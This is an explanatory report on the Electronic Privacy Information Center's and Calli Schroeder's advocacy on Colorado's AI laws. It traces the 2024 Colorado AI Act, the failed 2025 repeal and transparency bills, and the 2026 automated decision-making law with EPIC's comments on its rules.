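# Calli Schroeder and EPIC on US State AI Laws, with Colorado as the Main Case

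## The 2024 Colorado AI Act and the changes EPIC asked for

Calli Schroeder is Senior Counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has worked on privacy and civil liberties since 1994. According to her EPIC staff profile, *Calli Schroeder*, she joined in 2021, directs the AI and Human Rights Program and leads EPIC's international privacy work. She earned her law degree from the University of Colorado and is a member of the Colorado Bar. In May 2024, Colorado enacted the first broad US state law on automated decisions about people. EPIC wanted to strengthen the law, while much of the technology industry wanted to narrow or repeal it. Most of EPIC's public statements about the law in 2024 came from Schroeder's colleague Kara Williams or from a coalition that EPIC joined. Schroeder testified later, in August 2025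 and March 2026.

The law dealt with software that scores, ranks or screens people who apply for a job, a home, a loan or medical coverage, often without their knowledge. EPIC described the problem most fully in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), a closely related bill. Williams and EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, signed the testimony. They cited press reports of a renter who lost an apartment over an AI-generated score, and of a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using faulty AI to deny elderly patients coverage. They wrote that even people who know a company used such a system have no right to learn how it works, what personal data went into it or how heavily the company relied on it. They also cited a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 72% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with AI playing a role in a job interview, and 69% with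 AI screening tenants. The survey does not show how often the systems get people wrong, but the case for disclosure does not depend on knowing the error rate, since outsiders have little chance of finding it out without disclosure.

### What the Act required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act (the 2024 Act) on 17 May 2024. It never took effect because legislators postponed its 1 February 2026 start date and then replaced it with a narrower law. Nearly all the duties in the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, lending, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the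 price or terms. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. A résumé score that a recruiter weighs along with an interview would therefore count if it could change the result.

The Act's central obligation was a duty of care. Companies that make or substantially modify a system (developers) and companies that use one to make decisions about people (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people based on race, age, disability, sex or another protected trait.

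Developers also had to give deployers a summary of the kinds of data they had trained the system on, its known limits, how they had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. They had to describe on their websites the high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that its system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days.

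The act required more of deployers than of developers. Each deployer needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, which was a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. Deployers had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after they last used the system. A deployer that found discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

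Before deciding on a rental application, a landlord using a high-risk system had to tell the applicant that the system was in use, what it was for and, in plain language, what it was. If the landlord rejected the applicant, the landlord had to give the principal reasons, how much the system had contributed, and the types and sources of the data. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it met conditions that included not training the system on its own data. The duty of care and the notice requirements still applied.

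Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which expressly ruled out a private right of action, meaning that a harmed person could not sue under it. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Act set no fine of its own but made a violation a deceptive trade practice under existing state law. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the penalty is up to $20,000 per violation.

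### Objections from industry and the governor

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, but few supported it without reservations. In April 2024 the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to reject it. Its regional policy director, Kouri Marshall, wrote that a biased outcome can't always be traced to its source, which may be the training data or the human who approves the software's output. Marshall thought a law aimed only at AI would ignore offline discrimination, and preferred to strengthen Colorado's existing civil rights code. He also objected that the disclosure rules would expose business secrets and discourage smaller platforms from experimenting. The signed law partly addressed the concern about secrets. Developers had to give deployers only high-level summaries of training data, which they did not have to publish,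 and companies could withhold trade secrets.

The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, worried that rejected applicants might appeal any decision they disliked, because they cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated against them. The association also thought the definition of AI was broad enough to cover all software. That breadth matters less than it seems, because most of the duties applied only to systems that could change a consequential decision.

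Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations". In a letter to lawmakers, quoted in TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation, and he asked for changes before the law took effect. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails, according to the same article. Tatiana Rice and two colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, note in their brief *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) that Polis urged legislators to focus mainly on intentional discrimination. The Act as signed appears to cover disparate impact as well, where a rule that looks neutral falls harder on a protected group. Software rarely has anything like intent, so the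 governor's change would have defeated most of the Act's purpose.

### What EPIC's Scorecard asks of a bill

EPIC published its own standard for AI bills a month after the signing. *AI Legislation Scorecard* (Williams, 2024) gives lawmakers and journalists a list of minimum provisions for judging state and federal bills. Schroeder was one of five named contributors. The 2024 Act had the right kinds of provisions by this standard, but they were weaker than the ones EPIC listed.

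| Subject | 2024 Act | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | A ban; a duty of care alone is not enough |
| Testing | The deployer or its contractor assesses the system yearly | Impact assessments and audits at least yearly, with independent auditors |
| Who sees the results | The attorney general, on request | The enforcement agency, without asking; the public gets a summary |
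| When bias turns up | The deployer notifies the attorney general | The deployer pauses the system until it mitigates the bias, or retires it |
| Opting out | Notice of any opt-out right under state privacy law | A right to a human decision instead, at no disadvantage |
| Lawsuits by individuals | None | Yes, with statutory damages |

The Scorecard also calls for measures well beyond what Colorado attempted. Williams asks for bans on emotion recognition, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition, strict limits on collecting personal data, and consent from creators before developers train on their work. She wrote it for comprehensive AI bills and says that not every item suits a narrower one, so low marks on those items would be a poor measure of a law on consequential decisions. The Act was already close to her standard on the right to cure, which lets a company avoid a penalty by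 fixing a violation. She would allow it only for problems that a company finds through its own testing. The Act's defense covered those, as well as problems found through feedback the company had invited.

### The December 2024 letter

On 10 December 2024, EPIC and 12 other groups published an open letter to Colorado lawmakers. EPIC announced the letter in *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024). The signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The groups gave their reasons in slides for legislators, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*.

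The groups wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the right to an explanation and a human appeal, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They asked for a ban on selling or using discriminatory decision systems, and for a right for consumers and local district attorneys to go to court. They also wanted assessments to test whether a system works at all and whether it risks breaking labor, privacy or consumer law. Notices would have to include which personal traits a system measures, how it measures them, and why they matter to the decision. The groups cited Minnesota's privacy law as a model for explanations because it lets people learn what they might have done to get a different result. The groups said a company that could not explain a decision this way should not use the system.

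### A ban or a duty of care

The coalition argued for a ban on the grounds that American civil rights law prohibits discrimination whether or not the employer or landlord took care to avoid it, and has not required proof of intent for 50 years. The groups wrote that a mere duty of care would signal that software is held to a laxer standard than people, even though a single biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions. Fitzgerald and Williams made the same argument in Connecticut, where they proposed that a developer "shall not" supply a high-risk system that results in algorithmic discrimination.

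Rice and colleagues see the practical difference in much the same way. They expect that under a duty of care, enforcers would ask whether a company's precautions were proportionate to the circumstances and to industry standards. They think a company that had behaved reasonably could therefore escape liability for a discriminatory result, whereas under a ban the result would count against it.

Marshall's point about tracing bias is the best reply to this, although he made it against the bill as a whole. A developer may sell a sound product that a customer then uses with skewed data, and a flat ban on supplying systems that result in discrimination could make the developer liable for the resulting discrimination. The 2024 Act addressed this by limiting the developer's duty to intended and contracted uses. The objection is much weaker when applied to deployers, who choose the tool, make the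 decision, and are already prohibited from discriminating without software.

The 2024 Act did not relax that older prohibition. One clause preserved every right, claim and remedy available under other law, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under existing civil rights statutes. The coalition was right that the Act's duty of care set a lower standard than civil rights law, but that standard applied only to the attorney general's case under the new Act.

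### The presumption and the exceptions

A rebuttable presumption lowered that bar further. If a company had met the Act's other requirements, a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The December letter called such presumptions unnecessary and overbroad. The ACLU of Colorado's October slides, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), also list the presumption among the law's weak points. EPIC objected in the Connecticut testimony that the requirements for earning the presumption are mostly about documentation, and that no other anti-discrimination law excuses a company for keeping its records in order.

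How much this mattered depends on what the documents had to contain. Rice and colleagues observe that the Act required deployers to assess their systems for discrimination but prescribed no particular test or audit. They consider this partly a strength, since New York City had been criticized for mandating immature or ill-suited metrics. They also report advocates' fear that companies would have too much room to declare themselves fair. The presumption made that freedom a real weakness, because a company could pick a lenient test, write up the result and start any case with the presumption in its favor. The attorney general could set requirements for the presumption by rule, which might have closed much of the gap.

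The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further and warned that the presumption could make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. The Act's text gives little support for that warning, because it limited the presumption to enforcement actions by the attorney general and expressly excluded other claims. Some confusion in court was possible, but the Act did not shift the burden of proof in private civil rights suits.

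The exception for a "narrow procedural task" raised a different problem. The Act excluded any system intended to perform such a task, leaving a company that qualified with almost no obligations, but did not define the phrase. EPIC believed that Connecticut's sponsors had taken the same wording from the European Union's AI Act, which sits alongside much stronger privacy law. EPIC said a company might claim that screening résumés or pricing insurance is narrow and procedural, although such a bill is meant to cover exactly those decisions. Colorado's drafting makes the worry more plausible. The Act also excluded a list of ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and calculators, but covered any that became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The procedural-task exception had no such limit. The rule that a company must prove it qualifies for an exemption did not apply to it either, because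 that rule covered only the exemptions in a later section.

The coalition cited New York City's law on hiring software as a warning of what happens when companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. That law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and it requires employers to publish a bias audit. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and, according to EPIC, found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the coalition's point was that outsiders cannot tell which ones. Colorado's definition of a substantial factor was broader than New York's test, and the groups told legislators that narrowing it would "eviscerate" Colorado's law.

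### Who may sue

The coalition wanted people to be able to sue companies that stay quiet. According to its slides, Colorado treated a violation as an unfair trade practice but took away the consumer's right to sue that normally comes with one. EPIC argued in Connecticut that attorneys general have small staffs and many laws to enforce, so a company may reasonably bet that nobody will take action against it. EFF said that Illinois and Texas give people similar rights over their biometric data on paper, but that in practice those rights are worth far more in Illinois, where people can sue.

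That argument is persuasive for the notice and disclosure rules, where a breach is easy to establish once somebody looks, but less so for discrimination. The Colorado Technology Association's complaint about appeals would apply more strongly to lawsuits, since a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the software was biased and might sue to find out. Better explanations, which the coalition also asked for, would help with that. The groups also wanted to limit a company's chance to cure a violation to inadvertent breaches that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

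None of the signatories regarded the 2024 Act as their own bill. Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original version. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that the signed version was as good as he could hope for, given that he believed it originated in model legislation from Workday, a human resources software company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Many of the provisions that industry now wanted to change were compromises the groups had accepted reluctantly, and in their slides they warned legislators about reopening them. An early draft had let companies withhold anything they considered confidential or proprietary. The final text let them withhold only trade secrets and required them to tell consumers when they withheld something. The groups said that if legislators reopened that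 clause, they would push to delete it.

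## Schroeder's testimony against the 2025 repeal bill

Colorado legislators first tried to rewrite the 2024 Act in spring 2025, when Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Act's chief sponsor, introduced SB 25-318. No witness supported the bill at its hearing on 5 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), the Colorado Technology Association opposed it, the trade group TechNet and the state's bankers asked for changes, and the Colorado AFL-CIO stayed neutral. The committee killed the bill 5 to 2 on Rodriguez's own motion. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado AI Act Faces Potential Changes in Special Legislative Session* (2025), thought one reason for its failure was a dispute between developers and deployers over which of them should answer for a model's uses once it is on the market.

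That same month Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and others asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. The last attempt to delay it failed when Representative Brianna Titone, another of the Act's sponsors, filibustered, as Michael Simon recounts in *Colorado's AI Act*.

Polis then called a special session for 21 August, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, but he also put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez objected that a few days was too little time for the subject. Legislators introduced four bills on the law. One would have replaced the Act with technology-neutral language against discrimination, and another would have limited it to employment and public safety. EPIC opposed the third, HB 25B-1008, and supported the fourth, SB 25B-004.

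### The two bills

Both bills would have repealed the 2024 Act, including its impact assessments and its right of appeal. They differed on what a person would learn about a decision and who would be liable if the decision broke the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* came from two Democratic representatives, William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, and business groups favored it. The introduced text contained two new duties concerning AI systems that communicate with people. Deployers had to notify people before they dealt with an AI system that uses text, audio or visual communication to provide or deny a job, a home, a loan or a similar service. The notice had to name the system and its developer and give the deployer's contact details. A developer whose chatbot could pass for a human had to disclose that it was AI only if the person asked. Neither duty applied where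 the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable consumer.

Only the attorney general could enforce these rules. The bill also declared that companies could be liable under Colorado's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws for the AI they built or used. Companies selling AI to public bodies would have had to cover the costs if their products broke the rules.

Rodriguez's SB 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act, covered software that influenced an important decision, whether or not it communicated with anyone. Suppose a landlord buys a score for each rental applicant. The Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, the bill as introduced, would have required the landlord to tell the applicant beforehand that a system would be used, which one, and at what stage of the decision. Within 30 days of using it, the landlord would have had to give the applicant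 a list of the kinds and sources of personal information involved and the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the score. The applicant could have seen the data and corrected mistakes. Successful applicants would have received the list too, whereas the 2024 Act required an explanation only for people who got an adverse decision.

The Sunshine Act also made developers and deployers "jointly and severally" liable when the use of a system led to a violation of law, which generally means that a harmed person can recover the full damages from either company. A developer could avoid liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system, that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it had either prohibited the misuse or could not have foreseen it. This defense partly answered Chamber of Progress's objection about tracing bias, but a developer would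 still have shared liability when a customer used the system as intended and broke the law.

### Testimony from Schroeder and Williams

Schroeder testified against HB 25B-1008 in the House. The only available account is one sentence in an update from EPIC (2025), which does not include her words, the date or the committee. She most likely spoke on 21 August before the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee, which heard witnesses while the bill still contained the repeal.

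In the update, EPIC also wrote that the bill "provides no real protections because it merely reiterates existing law", though it did not attribute this argument to Schroeder. EPIC read the bill as only prohibiting companies from using AI to discriminate and from lying to customers about whether they use it.

Kara Williams testified for SB 25B-004 in the Senate the same day. EPIC describes her as its law fellow, although the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists her as representing herself. Twenty-six witnesses supported the bill, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. EPIC presented the bill as negotiated between public interest and labor groups on one side and schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses on the other. School executives wanted amendments and the Colorado Bankers Association was neutral, so the hearing showed less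 agreement than EPIC's account suggests.

### Whether the repeal bill offered "no real protections"

EPIC was right that the bill's ban on discrimination was not new. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025), the nonpartisan estimate of the bill's costs, notes that the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act already prohibits discrimination. A landlord who used software to turn away tenants because of their race would have broken the law even without the bill. The staff expected few additional complaints.

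"No real protections" is too strong a description of the whole bill. The bill required that job applicants be told when they were talking to software, which goes further than a ban on lying about it. It also spelled out that a person could file a discrimination complaint against the developer as well as the company that used the system.

It is close to the truth for people who never interact with the software. A program that ranks résumés for a manager does not communicate with the applicants, so the bill's notice requirement would probably not have applied. A rejected applicant could still have filed a discrimination complaint, but would have had little reason to suspect the software and no way to identify its developer. Existing law works best for people who already have evidence, and HB 25B-1008 would have left many people with none to start from.

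Discrimination law also doesn't address ordinary mistakes. If a tenant score includes a stranger's eviction, the applicant may lose the apartment even if no one discriminated. SB 25B-004 gave that applicant the right to see the score and correct the record, while HB 25B-1008 gave neither right. SB 25B-004 is therefore the better bill on this point, even for someone who thinks Colorado's discrimination law is strong enough.

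Some critics also objected that the repeal bill gave the attorney general sole power to pursue violations, even where people could already sue. This was a weaker argument. The introduced text said it did not alter anyone's existing rights, and Lindstedt made the point explicit in an amendment, according to TSS Colorado's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

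The bill's timetable strengthened EPIC's case. The bill would have repealed the 2024 Act in late November 2025 but started the new disclosure duties only on 1 January 2027. Coloradans would have had neither the Act nor its replacement for the 11 months after the Act's planned start in February 2026.

### Cost and paperwork

Supporters of HB 25B-1008 mostly argued that the 2024 Act cost too much. Lindstedt called it "heavy-handed", especially for deployers, and pointed out that no other state had followed Colorado. He told the committee he had hoped legislators would fix the Act and had not wanted to sponsor such a bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet considered the bill a big step in the right direction, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature*. Jon Nordmark, co-founder of the software company Iterate.ai, said the Act would force small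 developers to produce extensive documentation and explain complex systems in plain language. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora, who differ in political affiliation, wrote jointly that Colorado could not afford to let the Act take effect in its current form.

Public bodies were also worried about the cost. Carter, who sits on the Aurora school board, said the district had warned him that compliance would cost $1.5 million, according to Sara Wilson's *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* in Colorado Newsline. The state's budget director put the cost to state government at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis thought it could reach $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

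Legislative Council Staff estimated that repeal would save the state only about $67,000 a year. The staff counted only money that legislators had already approved, so their estimate does not refute the larger figures. The Judicial Department, whose software assigns risk scores to people on probation, had asked for seven positions, and legislators had funded half of one. Agencies also disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered, so any statewide estimate was uncertain.

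Even if the higher estimates were right, they were for the 2024 Act, which SB 25B-004 would also have repealed. Nordmark's complaint about documentation was a reason to cut the assessments, as both bills did, although the Sunshine Act still required developers to give deployers an analysis of legal risks. In their letter, the mayors objected to the 2024 Act "in its current form", which was not a reason to prefer either bill. To justify choosing HB 25B-1008, its supporters needed to show that telling people about a decision was itself too expensive.

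Opponents had a good argument against the Sunshine Act's required list of 20 characteristics. Brittany Morris Saunders, who leads the Colorado Technology Association, called the list "technically infeasible" and said it would burden small businesses most. Two officials from the Polis administration also thought the list could not be produced. Ranking the influence of each input is difficult with a complex model, and the bill as introduced required a new list for every person affected. Adam Burrows of the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, a group of small companies, argued that the bill also widened the definition of AI. The bill did cover more systems than the 2024 Act. It applied to any covered system that informed or influenced a decision, while the 2024 Act applied only when the output could change the result.

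Nina DiSalvo of the advocacy group Towards Justice replied that AI decisions could not be transparent without such explanations. A shorter list would have been a reasonable compromise. None of the objections to the list is a strong argument against telling people plainly that a landlord or employer is using a scoring system, or against letting them correct wrong data. HB 25B-1008 omitted the right to correct data and would have required notice only for systems that communicate with people.

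### How the session ended in a delay

The House committee approved HB 25B-1008 by 8 votes to 5 on 21 August, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Schroeder may have testified against it at that hearing. The next day the House Appropriations Committee voted 8 to 3 to remove everything from the bill except a delay of the 2024 Act until October 2026. Lindstedt said a special session was too rushed for the subject and asked for time to deal with it properly. Titone wanted a shorter delay, until May, because she thought the industry would stop negotiating if legislators gave it too much time.

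Within a day of the hearing, the committee removed the repeal language Schroeder had opposed. The public record contains no statement crediting EPIC's testimony for the change. Three days later, EPIC's 25 August update still described the bill as a repeal. The bill was awaiting a final vote by the full House when the session ended on 26 August, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff recorded it as lost.

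SB 25B-004 had cleared its first committee 4 to 3, on party lines. Rodriguez made several concessions. The Colorado General Assembly's amended *Senate Bill 25B-004* let public bodies direct people to an open-records request instead of sending them the list of characteristics. It also exempted banks' anti-fraud tools and developers who freely share all of a system's components. By Sunday 24 August Rodriguez had dropped the list altogether, according to Simon, and Democratic leaders told colleagues they had the framework of a deal.

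The deal broke down over liability, the same issue Stauss had identified in the spring. Simon and TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that late on Sunday, Rodriguez proposed an amendment that kept joint liability but removed the developer's defense for misuse by a customer. Technology companies said developers would leave for other states, none of which had such a rule. Rodriguez blamed "big tech" for refusing to accept liability and said that business, labor, consumer advocates and educators had come together. His account leaves out that the introduced bill protected developers that had taken care to prevent misuse. Removing that protection made the companies' objection much stronger.

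On Monday he replaced the whole bill with a delay of the 2024 Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off it in protest. School boards, school executives and business groups welcomed the extra time. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the delay passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14, and that nearly all the votes against it came from Democrats who wanted the Act to start on time. Polis signed it on 28 August.

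Lobbying on Rodriguez's bill was unusually heavy. Simon quotes an Axios Denver analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape it. The figure includes lobbyists on both sides, although Simon treats it as a measure of the industry's campaign against the law. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado as supporting the bill, and a firm working for Amazon and AT&T as registering on the first day only to monitor it. The total therefore doesn't show how many organizations wanted to defeat the bill.

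Simon saw the delay as a sign of the Act's resilience, since every duty in it had survived. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, who had testified for the Sunshine Act, was less hopeful. In *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025), she warned that the industry now had another legislative session to weaken the law or have it repealed. She was proved right in 2026, when legislators replaced the Act.

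## The 2026 replacement law and EPIC's comments on its rules

Colorado legislators replaced the 2024 Act in less than two weeks. Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act) on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Lindstedt, who had sponsored the 2025 repeal bill, and Titone, who had filibustered an earlier delay, both put their names to the bill. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

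### What the 2026 Act removed and kept

The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking or other output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators removed the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Legislators also removed legal services from the list of covered decisions.

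The remaining provisions mostly let people find out about a decision and contest it. Deployers must give notice before they use a system and explain its role after an adverse outcome. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Developers must still document their systems for deployers. The 2024 Act excused some small companies from several duties, but the new law is broader in this respect and applies to organizations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

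Most of these duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. That looks narrower than the 2024 Act, which required only that the output could change the result. A landlord could now argue that a score didn't actually change the result. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, so the burden of proof matters a lot. The statute lets the attorney general decide by rule who bears it.

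Legislators also limited the exception for "narrow procedural tasks," which EPIC had criticized in Connecticut's bill. It now excludes tasks that generate a prediction about a person or materially influence a decision, so a company can no longer claim that screening résumés is merely procedural.

### A rejected rental applicant under both laws

A woman might apply for an apartment from a large landlord, who buys a tenant score for her. The score is low because the screening company mixed up her file with that of a stranger who was once evicted.

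Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to tell her the principal reasons for the rejection, which should have revealed the eviction. She could then have corrected the record and appealed.

Under the 2026 Act, the landlord does not have to assess the system. The landlord can give the required notice through a prominent link near the application form. After rejecting the applicant, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role. It must also tell her how to learn the system's name, its developer, and the types, categories and sources of the data. The statute no longer expressly requires the landlord to give the principal reasons, so she might have to request her data to discover the eviction.

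She can have the false eviction record corrected, but the law does not require anyone to correct a score. To get a new decision, she needs a human review, which the landlord must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

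### Exemptions and enforcement

EPIC complained that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. The clearest examples are health care and insurance, which the Colorado General Assembly listed as covered subjects before exempting most of the companies involved. Hospitals, health insurers and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law owe patients little more than a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in decisions about employment or financial assistance. A patient whose insurer relied on faulty software to deny care, as the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges, would therefore gain almost nothing from the 2026 Act.

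The Act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they already fall under an older Colorado law on algorithms. That law prohibits unfair discrimination, so the exemption deprives their customers of an explanation more than of protection from bias. The state's insurance commissioner may write disclosure rules to provide for the missing explanations. The Act also excludes fraud prevention, advertising and medical devices under federal oversight. Lenders and schools can use notices they already send under federal law, although a lender's notice must also contain what Colorado requires.

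Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as before, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra position. That budget supports EPIC's earlier argument in Connecticut that attorneys general have too few staff to enforce such laws alone.

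The Act also settled the liability dispute that had caused the 2025 deal to fail. In discrimination suits under existing law, courts will decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A developer is not liable for uses it did not intend, market or contract for. The Act voids contract clauses that shift liability for a developer's or deployer's own discrimination onto the other.

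### EPIC's requests and the limits of rulemaking

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the disclosure after an adverse outcome and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also write other rules "as necessary to implement and clarify" the law, but he cannot use that power to restore what legislators removed.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted their requests on 13 July in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). The filing is a joint statement by the three organizations, not a personal one by Schroeder. The groups argued that legislators had already done a great deal to ease the burden on business, so the attorney general should read the remaining rights broadly.

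The groups accepted the definitions of ADMT and "materially influence" but feared that companies would read "consequential decision" too narrowly. They proposed listing examples, such as ranking workers for layoffs, placing students in gifted programs and assigning tenants to particular units. The attorney general could adopt most of these by rule, since they concern access to jobs, education or housing. The groups also wanted the term to cover electronic monitoring assignments and any use that could affect a person's emotional or reputational well-being. Covering those would require new legislation because they fall outside the statute's seven subjects.

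The groups also asked the attorney general for two smaller clarifications that would be easy to adopt. The first is that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision from the law, and the second is that the law covers a general chatbot if someone uses it to score applicants. The statute already supports these readings, because its exception for summarizing tools does not cover a score that materially influences a decision.

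**Adverse outcomes.** EPIC and its partners wanted the affected person's view, rather than the company's, to determine whether an outcome was adverse. They were right that a landlord who doubles an applicant's deposit should not be able to avoid the law by calling the decision an approval. But the statute already has an objective test, which covers denials, material reductions and materially worse terms that limit access. A rule could explain that test with examples but could not replace it with the consumer's own perception. The groups also argued that people lose some autonomy when software chooses for them, even if the result is just as good. That loss is hard to fit into a definition about losing access or getting worse terms.

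The request for specific disclosures has the firmest legal basis, because the statute directs the attorney general to clarify what they contain. The groups argued that people cannot correct errors without seeing the actual data. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, largely met this request. It required companies to disclose the principal reasons for a decision, the person's score, any inferences behind the decision, and the name of each data source. Our rental applicant would learn about the eviction from the rejection letter. Under the draft, a company would also violate the law if it could not explain how its system influenced the decision, which is close to what EPIC's coalition had asked for in December 2024.

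The groups wanted the notice that companies must give before using a system to describe the weight of each personal characteristic, the training data and the testing procedures. The statute requires the notice to say only that the company uses a system and how to learn more. The attorney general can set standards for plain language and visibility, but requiring a long list of new contents would probably take legislation.

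EPIC asked for a risk assessment before any company uses a system. It cited *Assessing the Assessments*, a June 2025 EPIC report in which Mayu Tobin-Miyaji argues that such assessments are critical for transparency and accountability and lists what a good one should contain. The practical case for them is strong. The rental applicant can find the false eviction in her own file, but finding out whether the software rejects Black or disabled applicants more often requires testing it on many people. Still, legislators had just repealed the assessment requirement, and an attorney general who restored it as a "clarification" would risk a lawsuit he might well lose.

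The groups relied on the Colorado Privacy Act to get around this. It already requires data protection assessments, which the attorney general can demand to see, and it lets people opt out of certain profiling. The groups asked that companies disclose in their notices whether their systems had gone through such an assessment. But the Privacy Act is an incomplete substitute, because it generally does not treat employees and job applicants as consumers. The 2026 Act had to set that exclusion aside for its own correction right. Companies also face some uncertainty about how the two laws interact, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked the attorney general to align their definitions and consumer rights.

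### Why 60 days cannot cure a lost apartment

Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. EPIC and its partners asked him to state that a cure will rarely be possible. They argued that by the time a company responds, someone else will have the job or apartment, and the house a buyer hoped to finance will be gone.

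The timetable supports them, because the 60 days begin only when the company receives the attorney general's notice. Before that, the landlord has up to 30 days to explain the rejection, the applicant has to notice that something is wrong and complain, and the attorney general's staff have to look into it. The landlord can still send a missing letter at that point, but another tenant will usually be living in the apartment.

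The groups blur the distinction between rejecting people by software, which the 2026 Act does not prohibit, and failing to notify, explain, correct or review, which violates it. A landlord whose notice page was offline for a day could fix the problem completely if nobody lost anything. But if a missing explanation kept an applicant from correcting her record in time, a later letter cannot undo the harm. The attorney general can treat these cases differently because the statute lets him decide when a cure is possible.

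EPIC also asked him to write a rule setting an end date for the right to cure, as legislators had done for the Privacy Act, whose cure period ended in January 2025. The groups warned of an "unlimited" free pass, but they seem to have overlooked that the statute already repeals the right to cure on 1 January 2030. Only the legislature could make that date earlier.

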